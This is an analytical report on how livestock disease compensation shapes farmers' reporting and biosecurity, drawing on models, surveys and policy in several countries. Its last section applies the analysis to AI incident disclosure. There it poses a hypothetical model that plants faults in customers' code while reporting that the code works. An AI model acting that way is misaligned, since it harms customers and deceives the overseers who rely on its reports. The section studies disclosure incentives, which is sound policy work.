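Generous compensation might encourage farmers to report disease but also make them less careful to keep it out, an effect called moral hazard. Paying less could reduce this carelessness, but it also gives farmers less reason to report.

### The moral hazard argument

The argument has three premises: compensation reduces what an outbreak costs the farmer, a farmer with less to lose takes less care, and less care leads to more disease.

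Compensation makes an outbreak cheaper for the farmer, but even a rate of 100 percent does not cover consequential losses. On Horan and Wolf's Michigan figures, these would come to about $232,000 a year on a farm with 200 dairy cows and $25,400 on one with 200 feeder steers. If better biosecurity made an outbreak 2 percentage points less likely each year, it would be worth $4,640 a year to the dairy farmer and about $500 to the owner of the steers, even if the state paid for every animal in full. Full compensation might therefore make the owner of the steers careless while the dairy farmer stays careful.

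Insurance against the remaining losses would weaken the incentive further, but many farmers can't get it. *Negotiating security and resilience*, an interview study of British poultry farming, found that several insurers offered cover for avian influenza before 2021. Many withdrew as outbreaks became more frequent, and the remaining policies were prohibitively expensive.

It is harder to show that farmers with less to lose take less care. In *Impact of Indemnity Expectations on Producer Biosecurity Effort*, Tonsor reported a 2017 survey of American pig producers. Of the 138 producers in the analysis, 30 percent expected no compensation if a major foreign disease reached their farm, and 38 percent expected compensation regardless of their biosecurity. The rest expected it only if they could document their biosecurity efforts. The producers then chose one or none of a set of hypothetical biosecurity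 packages that differed in cost, outbreak risk, market access and compensation status.

Farmers who expected no compensation and those who expected it unconditionally responded similarly to changes in the incentives to invest in biosecurity. When packages paid $1 more and cut risk by another 1 percent, the projected share investing rose by 6.6 percent among those expecting nothing and 7.4 percent among those expecting unconditional payment. When buyers instead paid $1 less per pig to farms without biosecurity, the increases were 5.7 and 5.0 percent. If compensation made farmers careless, those expecting none should have been keener to invest. However, these figures measure how farmers respond to new incentives, not how careful they already are, so they are only weak evidence against moral hazard.

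How careful farmers are also depends on how likely they think an outbreak is. *Decision-making in livestock biosecurity practices amidst environmental and social uncertainty* describes an experimental game, played mostly by students, in which players invested more in biosecurity when they had more information about disease nearby. They invested less when they knew more about their neighbours' precautions, perhaps because they relied on those precautions. Early reports may therefore make other farmers more careful, which would offset some of the moral hazard that compensation creates.

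Less care probably leads to more disease, but how much more depends on how the disease spreads. According to the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), wild birds were the main source of infection in the outbreak that began in 2022. Studies by the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), which pays indemnities for avian influenza, found that the most significant risk factor for egg farms was being in the control area around an existing case. Turkey farms were at greater risk if they were near wetlands, if wild birds could reach the feed or if visiting crews had no toilet. Farmers can fix the last two problems, but they have no control over how close an existing farm is to wetlands.

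### Full cover in the Gramig model

Gramig and colleagues proved that a farmer whose losses are all covered has no financial reason to spend on prevention. Normal profit is again π, and a healthy farm buys b units of biosecurity at a cost of w each. The model assumes that an infected farm stops buying biosecurity. It loses animals worth λ and has a consequential loss of χ, but receives compensation of τ if it reports the disease:

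- healthy farm: π − wb
- infected farm that reports: π − λ − χ + τ

If τ equals λ + χ, the infected farm ends up with its normal profit, π, which is more than the healthy farm keeps after paying for any biosecurity. With a normal profit of 100,000 and biosecurity costing 10,000, the healthy farm keeps 90,000 and the infected one 100,000.

The proof applies only if the state pays for lost business as well as for the animals. It does not show that paying 100 percent of the animals' market value removes the incentive for prevention, because the farmer still bears the loss of business.

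A single payment still has conflicting effects, since raising it makes reporting more attractive but infection less costly. Bureaucracy has the opposite effects. Hennessy's model in *Behavioral Incentives, Equilibrium Endemic Disease, and Health Management Policy for Farmed Animals* implies that a cumbersome veterinary authority can be good for society, because farmers take more care to prevent infection so they can avoid dealing with it. But a farmer whose herd is already infected can also avoid the authority by not reporting.

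Gramig and colleagues therefore used two instruments. A fine for hiding disease secures reports, and compensation depends on θ, the share of the herd that is infected when officials test it. Officials can't see how careful the farmer was, but a small outbreak is some evidence of care. Under the best payment rule in the model, the farmer's income after an outbreak is

ω(θ) = (U′)⁻¹[κ / (1 + μ(β′/β + g_b/g))]

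- g_b/g measures how much more likely a given θ becomes when the farmer takes more care.
- β′/β, a negative number, measures how much care reduces the expected burden of future outbreaks.
- μ measures how much the government would gain if the farmer took more care.
- κ is the cost to society of raising another dollar for compensation.
- (U′)⁻¹ converts the result into income, allowing for the farmer's dislike of risk.

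The farmer ends up with more when θ is at a level typical of careful farms. The formula doesn't guarantee that compensation falls steadily as θ rises, but Gramig and colleagues thought a steady fall would give the strongest incentive for biosecurity.

In Fraser's base case, the herd is worth 100, and biosecurity costs 10 and reduces the chance of an outbreak from 45 to 25 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of outbreaks on careful farms are small, compared with 40 percent on careless ones. The table shows the farmer's average cost, which is the value of uncompensated animals plus any spending on biosecurity.

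| Compensation | Cost without biosecurity | Cost with biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 70 for every outbreak | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| 80 for a small outbreak, 30 for a large one | 22.5 | 17.5 |

A careful farmer with an outbreak receives 70 on average under both schemes, but biosecurity pays for itself only under the graded one. But the graded scheme's payment of 30 may be too little to make a farmer report a large outbreak. If a quick sale would bring 50 and officials find one hidden infection in ten, the fine for hiding an outbreak has to be 180, nearly twice the value of the herd.

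Gramig and colleagues warned against using a falling payment for extremely contagious diseases such as foot-and-mouth disease and avian influenza, which can infect a herd however careful its owner is. The share of animals infected may then mostly reflect how long the virus has been on the farm. For these diseases they suggested compensation that rises with the farmer's losses, plus extra money if tests show that only a small part of the herd is infected. They would keep the fine for hiding disease.

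They also described a better solution for a government that can observe biosecurity directly, which is to set a standard and compensate only farms that meet it. The United States now attempts this for avian influenza.

### When infected animals become profitable

Very high payments can make farmers careless, and can also encourage them to produce infected animals. Kuchler and Hamm pointed out that a farmer can supply infected animals either by searching the flock for them or by producing more. If farmers can breed or infect animals deliberately, a high enough payment will make this profitable. There is also no natural limit to what the government might spend, because animals reproduce.

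In their model of scrapie, farmers find a share f of the susceptible sheep each year, and the number of susceptible sheep otherwise grows at a rate g. Both can rise with the payment, p. If S of the Q sheep in the country are susceptible, raising the payment reduces their number only if

(1 − S/Q)·df/dp > dg/dp

Suppose 1 percent of sheep are susceptible and a higher payment leads farmers to find another 5 percent of those susceptible sheep each year. The number of susceptible sheep will fall unless the payment also raises their growth rate by more than 4.95 percentage points.

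Kuchler and Hamm doubted that farmers were deliberately producing scrapie, because scientists didn't know how it spread and farmers were unlikely to have worked it out in secret. Deliberate infection would be much easier with foot-and-mouth disease or avian influenza, since one infected animal can infect a whole herd or flock within days. The allegations from Egypt and Britain involved these diseases. Keeping the payment below the value of a healthy animal removes most of the temptation, except for farmers who can't sell their healthy animals.

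### Penalties for late reports

The Australian state of Victoria combines generous compensation with a severe penalty. According to Agriculture Victoria's *Compensation in an emergency animal disease outbreak*, the state values animals as if they were healthy, at the date of the first report or the first restrictions, whichever was earlier. It also pays for animals that die before the cull if an inspector certifies that the disease killed them. Farmers who report promptly therefore don't lose money when officials are slow, whereas British poultry farmers did. But the state may refuse compensation to an owner who reported late, failed to report, or committed an offence that caused or contributed to the outbreak.

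The objection to such a penalty is that a farmer who is already late has less reason to come forward. South Korea instead reduces compensation in steps, so a late farmer can still gain by reporting. The table compares the two approaches with invented figures for a herd worth 100. The value of hiding the disease, after allowing for the chance of discovery, falls as the animals become visibly ill.

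| Days since first signs | Value of hiding | Refusal after three days | Graded reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 45 | 80 | 65 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Under the refusal rule, a farmer who misses the deadline is better off hiding the disease. The rule also gives no financial reason to report on the first day instead of the third. The graded scale pays more the earlier a farmer reports, and reporting always pays more than hiding.

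An advantage of the deadline is that a farmer who can still meet it has a lot to lose by waiting. The surge in scrapie reports in 1993 suggests that such deadlines can work, but those farmers knew the date. A farmer whose cow has been lame for a week may not know when the disease began or whether an official will consider the report late. Refusing compensation can also punish an honest mistake, such as mistaking the disease in sheep for a common foot infection and treating them for that.

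The objection is therefore strong against refusing all payment but weaker against a modest reduction. A government can mostly answer it by treating farmers who report late much better than those whose infected animals are discovered by officials. It could promise a third of market value to anyone who reports before officials find the disease. That would often be enough to make reporting worthwhile, because visibly sick animals sell for little.

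The promise would work less well for diseases that animals recover from, such as foot-and-mouth disease in pigs, because the value of hiding the disease can rise again while compensation is still falling. The government would then have to rely on inspections and fines.

### Levies and restocking payments in Australia

Australian livestock industries pay part of the cost of an outbreak. According to Animal Health Australia's *EADRA compensation and valuation*, governments cover 80 percent of eligible costs, including compensation, for foot-and-mouth disease, and the affected industries cover 20 percent. The federal government initially underwrites the industry share and recovers it over time through levies on producers.

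The levy gives an individual farmer hardly any extra reason to take care. If an outbreak costs A$50 million and 10,000 farms share the industry's A$10 million equally, each pays A$1,000, including the farm where the outbreak started. Industry organisations have a much stronger incentive, because they can reduce the industry's total bill by persuading members to improve biosecurity. They also gain influence over policy. Choices' *Splitting the Bills* reports that groups sharing the costs wanted a say in how Australia manages animal disease.

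A levy on all producers also avoids a weakness of voluntary insurance. The Michigan State University presentation warns that the farmers who take the least care would be the most likely to buy it. If farmers had to pay much of the cost, careful ones would drop out.

Australian owners can receive a second payment when officials allow them to restock. If equivalent animals then cost more than the first payment, the state may pay the difference. An owner who received A$150,000 for 100 cattle would get another A$30,000 if replacements cost A$1,800 each. Valuers therefore don't have to guess future prices, as some did in Britain in 2001. Animal Health Australia's *Valuation and compensation in a cost shared emergency animal disease response* describes the first payment as a way to remove disincentives to report. The second payment should help with that too, since a farmer who reports early in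 an epidemic doesn't have to worry that prices will rise before restocking. Neither payment covers lost income, so the farmer still has a reason to prevent disease.

### Biosecurity audits in the United States

At first, APHIS paid full compensation in the avian influenza outbreak of 2014–15 whether or not a farm had a biosecurity plan. It has added conditions in three stages:

- From February 2016, larger commercial farms had to state that they had a biosecurity plan and were following it when officials detected the disease.
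- A rule of August 2018 required state agencies to audit these plans at least once every two years. The audits were of documents only.
- Since 31 December 2024, farms in two higher-risk groups have had to pass an audit that includes a visual inspection.

The paper audits were a poor test of how careful farms were. By late 2024 no farm was failing them, yet investigators kept finding biosecurity lapses on infected farms that had plans. Since 2022, 67 commercial farms had been infected at least twice, 19 of them three or more times. APHIS had paid farms with repeated infections about $227 million in indemnities, roughly 18 percent of its spending on indemnity and compensation in the outbreak.

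APHIS justified the 2024 rule partly by the risk that producers would neglect biosecurity if they expected the agency to keep paying. The repeated infections are consistent with such neglect but don't prove that compensation caused it. A flock beside a wetland could catch the virus twice despite reasonable precautions, and a careless producer might have been just as careless without compensation.

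Under the 2024 rule, a previously infected farm must pass an audit, normally in person, before it restocks. It must then pass a virtual audit every six months until its state is free of the disease. A farm in the buffer zone, usually 3 to 10 kilometres from an infected farm, must have passed an audit in the six months before it brings in birds. Farms that don't comply can still restock, but APHIS won't compensate them for the new birds if those birds catch the virus.

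APHIS also pays nothing for birds brought into the infected zone, closer to the outbreak, if they become infected within 14 days after officials lift the controls. This discourages early restocking, but it means the owners of such birds have no compensation to gain by reporting.

Smaller farms, including those that keep fewer than 75,000 laying hens or raise fewer than 100,000 broilers a year, are exempt from the audits. The exemption adds little moral hazard overall, because larger farms raise more than 99 percent of American broilers and 97 percent of turkeys. With the exemption, small producers, who might not manage the paperwork, can still expect payment if they report.

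The evidence that audits prevent infection is weak. Before audits became compulsory, no previously infected farm that volunteered for one was reinfected within 180 days of the audit and restocking. In buffer zones, fewer than 3 percent of audited farms became infected in that time. APHIS acknowledged that the data were limited because the audits were voluntary, and the farms that volunteered may have been unusually careful. Chance could also explain the absence of reinfections. If 5 percent of restocked farms would normally be reinfected within 180 days, there is about a one in five chance that a group of 30 would have no reinfections.

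The outbreak continued after the rule took effect. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (2026) counted 205 infected flocks, 97 of them commercial, in the 90 days to 9 April 2026. Wild birds were still bringing in the virus, and there might have been more cases without the audits, so these figures don't show that the audits failed. Comparing farms just above and just below the size limits would be a better test, if there are enough such farms.

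The new audits seem harder to pass than the old ones. According to Minnesota Turkey's *Biosecurity Compliance Audit Program (BCAP)*, auditors had carried out 47 audits in the state since the autumn 2025 outbreak began, and some farms needed several rounds of corrections. Auditors check for gaps wider than an inch that could let wildlife into the barns. They also assume that anything missing from the written plan isn't being done, so paperwork still matters.

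Poultry Times reported that the government was covering up to 75 percent of the cost of correcting the most serious risks. At that rate, a $40,000 repair costs the farmer $10,000, so it is worthwhile if it saves at least that much in expected losses. Unlike a cut in compensation, the subsidy encourages prevention without making reporting less attractive. The government also raised the payment for a laying hen to $16.94, 2.41 times the previous rate. Higher payments weaken the incentive to prevent disease, so the audits matter more.

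APHIS (2025) reopened the 2024 rule for public comment until 14 April 2025, and the Federal Register still listed it as an interim rule in July 2026. A separate final rule, APHIS's *National Poultry Improvement Plan and Auxiliary Provisions*, also made compensation for the milder form of avian influenza conditional on following a biosecurity plan.

### Conditions and willingness to report

Surveys suggest that American farmers would accept conditions on compensation. In Tonsor's survey, producers who expected compensation only with documented biosecurity responded most strongly to packages that paid more and reduced risk further. The projected share of these producers investing rose by 10.9 percent, compared with 7.4 percent among those who expected unconditional payment. Tonsor concluded that clear conditions encourage care. But the researchers did not assign these expectations at random,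 and producers who already kept good records may have been more likely to expect a scheme that rewarded them.

In *A latent class analysis of biosecurity attitudes and decision-making strategies of swine producers* (2024), Baye, Zia and colleagues asked 422 American pig producers about government funds that depended on showing a biosecurity plan. About 80 percent agreed that such funds would motivate them to invest in biosecurity, and 85 percent agreed that they would promptly report suspected infections. These are stated intentions, and the questions did not offer unconditional funds for comparison, so the producers may have been responding to the money rather than the condition. Conditions can also deter farmers. In a Spanish study cited by Baye and colleagues, farmers were less likely to buy livestock insurance if it required them to have biosecurity measures in place already.

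When compensation depends on biosecurity, the timing of the biosecurity check probably matters more for reporting than the condition itself. A farmer who passed an audit last month can be fairly confident of payment when birds start dying. If officials assess biosecurity only after the outbreak, the farmer has to report without knowing whether they will find a reason to refuse payment. A farmer who skipped or failed the audit has no compensation to lose by staying silent, so stricter audits could reduce reporting by the farms most likely to become infected. The condition is less risky for avian influenza, which large poultry farms would find hard to hide for long, than for a disease that spreads slowly or is easy to miss.

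## Losses and motives that payment for animals does not reach

Many farmers never suspect that their animals have a notifiable disease, as happened with the lame ewes at Prestwick Hall in 2001, so compensation can't influence whether they report it. Those who do suspect one may stay silent because they dread a false alarm, distrust the vets who would come, or expect their neighbours to blame them for a cull. If these are the usual reasons for silence, low compensation is only a secondary cause, and raising it would bring few extra reports.

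### Diseases that farmers don't recognise

In *English Pig Farmers’ Knowledge and Behaviour towards African Swine Fever Suspicion*, Guinat, Wall and colleagues (2016) surveyed 109 pig farmers online, nearly all of them in England. They asked what the farmers would think if their pigs were feverish, lethargic, eating less and dying in large numbers. These are all signs of African swine fever, but only 18 farmers said they would suspect it at once. Some of the others would consider it only if the pigs had not improved after a few days, and the rest would not consider it at all. Several said they would first think of a common pig disease with similar signs.

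Asked separately, 67 percent said they would immediately report African swine fever if they suspected it. But even if all 18 did so, only about one farmer in six would report these signs at once on their own judgement. Higher compensation could raise that share only if it also made more farmers think of the disease. About 83 percent would ask a vet straight away, so detection would often depend on whether the vet thought of the disease.

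Expected costs made little difference to farmers' answers. Of those who thought a false alarm would cost them money, 72 percent said they would report a suspicion at once, compared with 64 percent of the rest. Awareness of recent outbreaks abroad made more difference. Of the farmers who had heard of them, 73 percent said they would report at once, compared with only two of the 12 who had not.

These farmers were probably better informed than most, since they chose to answer a survey about the disease and nearly two-thirds kept more than 1,000 pigs. Smallholders elsewhere often know less. In *Understanding Smallholder Pigkeepers’ Awareness and Perceptions of African Swine Fever*, only two of ten focus groups, which included 52 Ukrainian pig keepers in total, listed increased deaths as a sign of the disease. In *African swine fever knowledge, attitudes and practices of pig farmers*, only 21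 of 71 farmers surveyed in the West Indies had heard of it.

### The Norwegian scrapie survey

Norway is a good test of what generous payment can achieve. If officials confirmed scrapie on a farm in 2002, they destroyed all its sheep and goats and left it empty for two years. The state paid a standard sum for each animal and the full cost of cleaning the farm, and it kept paying the farm's production subsidies while it was empty.

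*Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs* (Hopp, Vatn and Jarp, 2007) is based on an anonymous questionnaire sent to 3,000 randomly chosen farmers with at least ten breeding sheep. Of the 1,973 farmers whose replies were analysed, 97 percent said they would report a sheep with signs of scrapie, and 71 percent said it was very important that the government paid for the control measures.

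Farmers answered very differently when asked about a less obvious case. Listeriosis, a bacterial infection common in Norwegian sheep, can look like scrapie, so farmers should treat a sheep that doesn't recover from it as a scrapie suspect. Only 21 percent said they would notify the official vet about such a sheep. Another 51 percent said they would ask their own vet to look again, and the rest said they would kill it or send it to slaughter.

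| Farmers' answers elsewhere in the survey | Would notify the official vet | Would kill or slaughter the sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised one sign of scrapie | 17 percent | 36 percent |
| Recognised all five signs | 29 percent | 15 percent |
| Free examination very important | 26 percent | 29 percent |
| Free examination less important | 17 percent | 28 percent |
| Eradicating scrapie from the flock very important | 25 percent | 24 percent |
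| Eradicating scrapie from the flock less important | 13 percent | 34 percent |
| Government payment very important | 22 percent | 29 percent |
| Government payment less important | 19 percent | 27 percent |

Hopp and colleagues found that farmers who knew the signs of scrapie were more likely to report it instead of quietly disposing of the sheep, as were farmers who wanted to get rid of the disease. Both associations held after adjustment for farmers' other answers. Farmers who valued free examination were more likely to choose the official vet over their own, but not clearly more likely to report instead of staying silent. Farmers' views on government payment made so little difference that the researchers left them out of the final statistical model.

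Payment may still have mattered. Every farmer had the same generous terms, so the survey can't show how many would have reported for half the money. But full payment was plainly not enough to bring in most suspect sheep. Farmers reported only 39 scrapie suspects in 2002, while listeriosis alone should have killed at least 800 sheep with neurological signs each year. Hopp and colleagues pointed out that farmers were not necessarily hiding anything, since many may have assumed the signs came from a familiar disease.

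### The cost of a false alarm

Vague signs usually turn out to be something else, so a farmer's decision can depend on what a false alarm would cost.

Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues (2010), in *To report or not to report*, studied what Dutch poultry farmers feared about reporting avian influenza. They held focus groups with officials, vets and farmers' representatives, interviewed five farmers and four vets, and then put a questionnaire online. After a report, officials parked outside the farm and walked in wearing white suits and carrying red cases, so in flat countryside the whole village soon knew. Officials could close the farm until test results came back, usually within 48 hours, and the state paid nothing for the closure. Some farmers also complained that state vets knew little about poultry or behaved arrogantly.

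In the questionnaire, 27 percent of farmers wanted to be at least 90 percent certain before reporting, compared with 7 percent of vets. Nearly half the farmers expected a false alarm to cost them money, and almost as many expected it to harm the farm's image. These percentages are rough because only 33 farmers answered, compared with 334 vets. In the discussions, several farmers admitted sending suspect birds to slaughter. Elbers, Gorgievski and colleagues' *A socio-psychological investigation into limitations and incentives* (2010), a parallel study of classical swine fever, found essentially the same barriers among pig farmers.

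Elbers and colleagues concluded that compensation was not a strong enough incentive to report, even though farmers received more for healthy birds than for sick or dead ones under the Dutch rules. In the years after the 2003 epidemic, several farmers waited weeks to report death rates well above the legal threshold. However, many farmers thought the threshold made no sense, so they may not have believed they had anything to report.

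The Netherlands had already tried sparing farmers most of the losses from a false alarm. In spring 2006, classical swine fever broke out in Germany near the Dutch border. From 6 April, Dutch farmers whose pigs had vague symptoms could ask their own vet to send blood to the national laboratory, without officials visiting or closing the farm. In nine weeks 156 farms sent samples, whereas farmers normally reported only a few suspect cases a year, according to Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and van der Velden (2023), in *To Report or Not to Report*. Farmers told them they would not otherwise have reported these pigs.

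The scheme's results are better evidence than a questionnaire because they show what farmers did. The scheme offered no extra money for animals, yet it produced far more tests than usual. However, the nearby outbreak must have made farmers more alert, and the rules required samples from pigs on antibiotics, so some farmers submitted samples only because they had to. All the samples were negative, so the scheme does not show what owners of infected herds would have done.

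Pig farmers who used a test to rule out classical swine fever still had to pay the vet and the postage. Elbers, Gorgievski-Duijvesteijn and colleagues surveyed 65 of these farmers afterwards (*Toepassing van uitsluitdiagnostiek voor klassieke varkenspest bij a-specifieke klinische problemen op varkensbedrijven*), and many said they would not use the test again if they had to pay these costs. Even a small fee can deter a farmer who thinks the disease is very unlikely.

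### Blame and resistance to culling

Reputation also mattered to pig farmers in Bulgaria, Germany and western Russia. In *Attitudes and beliefs of pig farmers and wild boar hunters towards reporting*, Vergne, Guinat and colleagues (2014) analysed 243 farmers' answers to an online questionnaire, and 87 percent said they would report suspected African swine fever the same day. The share was 74 percent among farmers who expected a report to damage their local reputation and 96 percent among those who expected it to improve their reputation. Farmers were also less likely to say they would report the same day if they expected to wait more than a week for laboratory results or thought they could handle an outbreak themselves. Only 32 farmers said they would not report the same day, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

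Neighbours have a stronger reason for anger when one farmer's report can get their own pigs culled. The Philippines has culled pigs within a fixed radius of confirmed cases, including pigs with no symptoms. *Understanding the knowledge, attitudes, and practices of stakeholders* (2025) attributed non-reporting in Abuyog partly to fear of these culls, but its survey of 392 people, 333 of them pig farmers, did not measure that fear directly. Of the respondents who had seen suspected cases and not reported them, 36 percent said they wanted to avoid conflict with neighbours, and the others gave no reason.

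Neighbours may resent a farmer whose report leads officials to cull their herds. Suppose 20 neighbours each lose seven pigs worth $100 apiece, and the state pays 80 percent of the value. Together they lose $2,800, plus any lost income. Paying the farmer who reported more would not reduce their loss and might make them angrier. Neighbours can also lose money even if their pigs survive. *Acceptability of African Swine Fever (ASF) control measures among pig farmers* (Moskalenko, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) reports that farmers in Estonian focus groups named low meat prices and distress as consequences of being in a restriction zone.

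Some owners object to the cull itself. In December 2025, farmers in Ariège, in south-western France, blockaded a farm to stop officials killing a herd of about 200 cattle after a case of lumpy skin disease, a viral infection spread by biting insects. The state compensates owners for such culls, but the protesters wanted the state to spare healthy animals and vaccinate more widely. Police cleared the blockade and the cull went ahead. Resisting a cull is different from hiding a disease, but a farmer who has seen a neighbour's whole herd culled because of one sick cow has a reason to hesitate before calling a vet.

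### Intentions and behaviour

Most of this evidence comes from asking farmers what they would do in a situation they had never faced. The law requires them to report, so they know which answer is expected. Vergne and colleagues reasoned that farmers who admit they would not report probably mean it, while some of those who promise to report will wait or sell. They cite a study in which 57 percent of participants failed to act on an intention to use condoms. Their own figure of 87 percent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

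The Abuyog survey found a similar gap. About 90 percent of respondents agreed that they were likely to report possible cases, yet 74 percent said they slaughtered pigs with possible signs of the disease. Respondents with better attitudes towards reporting scored slightly worse on reporting practice. In the West Indies, 70 of the 71 farmers skipped the question about reporting a large number of deaths. The one who answered said they would not call a vet because they feared a cull.

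Such surveys are useful for finding obstacles, such as signs of disease that farmers can't name or procedures they don't understand. They are a poor guide to how much money matters, because farmers can more comfortably admit to ignorance than to selling sick pigs for profit, and a survey that doesn't vary the compensation rate can't show that the rate is unimportant. Barnes and colleagues also found that researchers outside economics have seldom asked about payment.

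### Paying for consequential loss

Governments can respond to some of these worries by paying for more than the animals. Denmark adds 20 percent to the value of culled animals to cover consequential loss. This is simple to administer, but an animal's value is a poor guide to the cost of an empty farm. If a dairy cow were worth $2,000 and a feeder steer $1,200, a 20 percent supplement would pay $400 for the cow and $240 for the steer. That is about a third of a year's lost business for the cow but nearly twice the loss for the steer, based on Horan and Wolf's Michigan figures. The dairy farmer would still have a strong reason not to report disease, while the owner of the steers could profit from downtime.

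In July 2024, the United States began paying farmers directly for milk lost from cows infected with H5N1 avian influenza, which had first been confirmed in dairy cattle in Texas that March. Officials did not order culls of infected herds, so the main losses came from reduced milk production and trade restrictions. CCOF's *USDA to Accept Applications for Expanded Emergency Livestock Assistance Program* gives the payment formula, which assumes 21 days without milk and seven at half yield, equal to 24.5 days of milk. Farmers could claim only with a positive test confirmed by the national veterinary laboratory, according to the USDA Farm Service Agency's *Emergency Assistance for Livestock, Honeybees and Farm-Raised Fish Program* (2025).

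A farm loses a sick cow's milk whether or not it tests, so the payment is a clear gain from testing. But testing also brings quarantine, which the payment does not cover. If the formula paid $15 a day for each sick cow, a farm with 100 sick cows would receive $36,750 and one with five would receive about $1,840, yet quarantine might cost both farms about the same. The payment therefore gives farmers the least incentive to test early in an outbreak, when few cows are sick and a test would do most to stop the virus spreading.

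Voluntary testing did not visibly increase after the government announced the payments on 27 June. By then, officials had confirmed 132 infected herds, about a third of them in the previous three weeks (Clayton, *Dairies to Receive Aid for H5N1 Losses*, 2024). By mid-August the total was about 190 (Manitoba Co-operator, *US undercounts bird flu in cattle as farmers shun testing*, 2024). Confirmations therefore fell from about 15 a week just before the announcement to about eight a week afterwards. This does not prove that the payments had no effect, because the virus may have been spreading more slowly.

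Interviews suggest that official counts of dairy herds with bird flu left out many infected herds. Joe Armstrong, a University of Minnesota vet, estimated that Minnesota's true total was three to five times the official nine, according to Farm Policy News' *US Likely Undercounting Bird Flu Cases in Dairy Cattle* (2024). Farmers, vets and other experts said farmers did not test mainly because they did not think the virus was serious or because the incentives to test did not cover the losses they expected. An industry representative told NOTUS (2024) that Idaho farmers with sick cows were choosing not to test because a positive result would alert regulators.

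Farmers may have overestimated some of the losses they feared. KFF Health News' *How America Lost Control of the Bird Flu* reports that, early on, they worried the government might block their milk sales or order culls. Vets asked the agriculture department for money and confidentiality for farmers who agreed to test, but said they got no response. By January 2025, the Minnesota Board of Animal Health's *What dairy farmers need to know about H5N1 testing* (2025) was telling farmers that they could still sell milk from healthy cows. Clearer terms at the start might have done more to encourage testing than a slightly higher payment.

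On 16 December 2024 the government began a national programme of milk testing, so detection depended less on farmers' decisions. By late August 2025 officials had confirmed 1,076 infected herds in 17 states, according to Nonnenmann and Hagevoort (2025). The increase can't be credited to the payments, because the virus had spread and the detection method had changed.

### Putting a price on reluctance

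Economists can reply that enough money would offset many of these motives. A farmer who dreads gossip may still accept it if the payment is large enough, and D in the reporting condition can include that dread along with the cost of downtime. If the shame of a report feels as bad as losing 25,000, the invented farmer's gain of 15,600 on the best terms falls 9,400 short, and the state has to raise the compensation rate from 75 to about 81 percent. A larger payment might also have satisfied the American dairy farmers who said that the incentives did not cover their losses.

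The reply works less well when the shame is stronger. If the shame feels like a loss of 60,000, the compensation rate has to rise to about 103 percent. Officials can't tell which farmers feel this way, so they would have to pay everyone more than a healthy herd is worth. An owner who felt no shame and lost little from downtime could then profit from infection.

Money can also encourage farmers to look for disease, as the surge in scrapie reports in 1993 suggests. But those farmers knew that scrapie was in the country and had months to search. If the chance of African swine fever on a farm is one in 1,000 a year, learning to recognise it is worth about 16 a year to the invented farmer, who gains 15,600 by reporting. Doubling the gain would raise that to about 31, which would still hardly justify an evening at a training course. Free vet visits and tests would find the disease more cheaply.

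Compensating neighbours could reduce the blame on a farmer who reports disease, provided the payments cover losses from movement bans as well as culls. Payment is unlikely to persuade owners who would not let healthy animals be killed for any sum. To persuade them, the government would have to change the cull itself, for example by testing nearby herds and killing only the infected ones, as under China's 2019 plan.

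## What an indemnity for disclosing AI failures would require

An AI developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its product faces a choice much like the farmer's. Suppose a company sells a model that writes software for other businesses. Its engineers find that the model has been putting faults into customers' code and reporting that the code works. No customer has noticed. The company will have to withdraw the model if it discloses the sabotage, but if it stays silent, it can keep selling the model until a replacement is ready and then move customers over in a routine update.

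This company has more reason to stay silent than most farmers do, because it keeps its full revenue and the update removes the faulty product from view. But the update does not repair the code that customers already have, and customers who don't know about the sabotage won't check that code. Disclosure would therefore be useful even after the model is gone, just as officials still need to trace animals sold before a cull.

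AI laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to disclose some failures but don't compensate them for doing so, so a cash indemnity would be new. The closest precedent is an American indemnity scheme for banned pesticides, and the rest of the design has to be inferred from livestock compensation.

### The developer's losses

Suppose the model earns $100 million a month after running costs and a replacement is three months away. Withdrawing the model then costs $300 million. Disclosure brings four further losses:

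- $100 million from customers who move to competitors and don't return
- $150 million in damages to customers whose code the model sabotaged
- $100 million in penalties and the cost of investigations
- $50 million in lost sales of other products, because of the damage to the company's reputation

If the company stays silent, there is a 30 percent chance that an employee, customer or researcher exposes the sabotage. If that happens, the company loses the $300 million in revenue and another $600 million, because customers and courts treat concealment more harshly than an honest report. Silence is worth 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 600, or $30 million on average. As in the reporting condition for farmers, disclosure has to be worth at least as much for the company to choose it.

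| Terms for a developer that discloses | Value of disclosing ($ million) | Chance of exposure needed to make disclosure worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| No payment or protection | −400 | 78 percent |
| 75 percent of the model's value | −175 | 53 percent |
| Protection from all legal costs | −150 | 50 percent |
| 100 percent of the model's value | −100 | 44 percent |
| 75 percent, with protection from penalties and investigations only | −75 | 42 percent |
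| 75 percent, with protection from all legal costs | 75 | 25 percent |

Even paying the model's full value is not enough on its own, because the other losses are larger than that value. Cash alone would have to reach $430 million, or 143 percent of the model's value. A 75 percent payment with full legal protection would be enough, but the sabotaged customers would get no damages unless the state paid them.

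These figures are invented, but developers have reason to fear the legal costs. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, liability makes companies reluctant to share incidents, since anyone suing for damages needs a record of the harm. The costs can also be large because one fault affects many users. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) cites average times of 0.744 minutes for an AI to make a diagnosis from a scan and 3.623 minutes for a doctor. At those speeds, a faulty system installed on 100 machines could misdiagnose patients at almost 500 times the rate of one doctor who makes the same error.

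Regulators could add to those costs. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can subpoena a company's documents. A developer that admitted its model had deceived customers could reasonably expect a subpoena.

### Current duties to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Both require a report of any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

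- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
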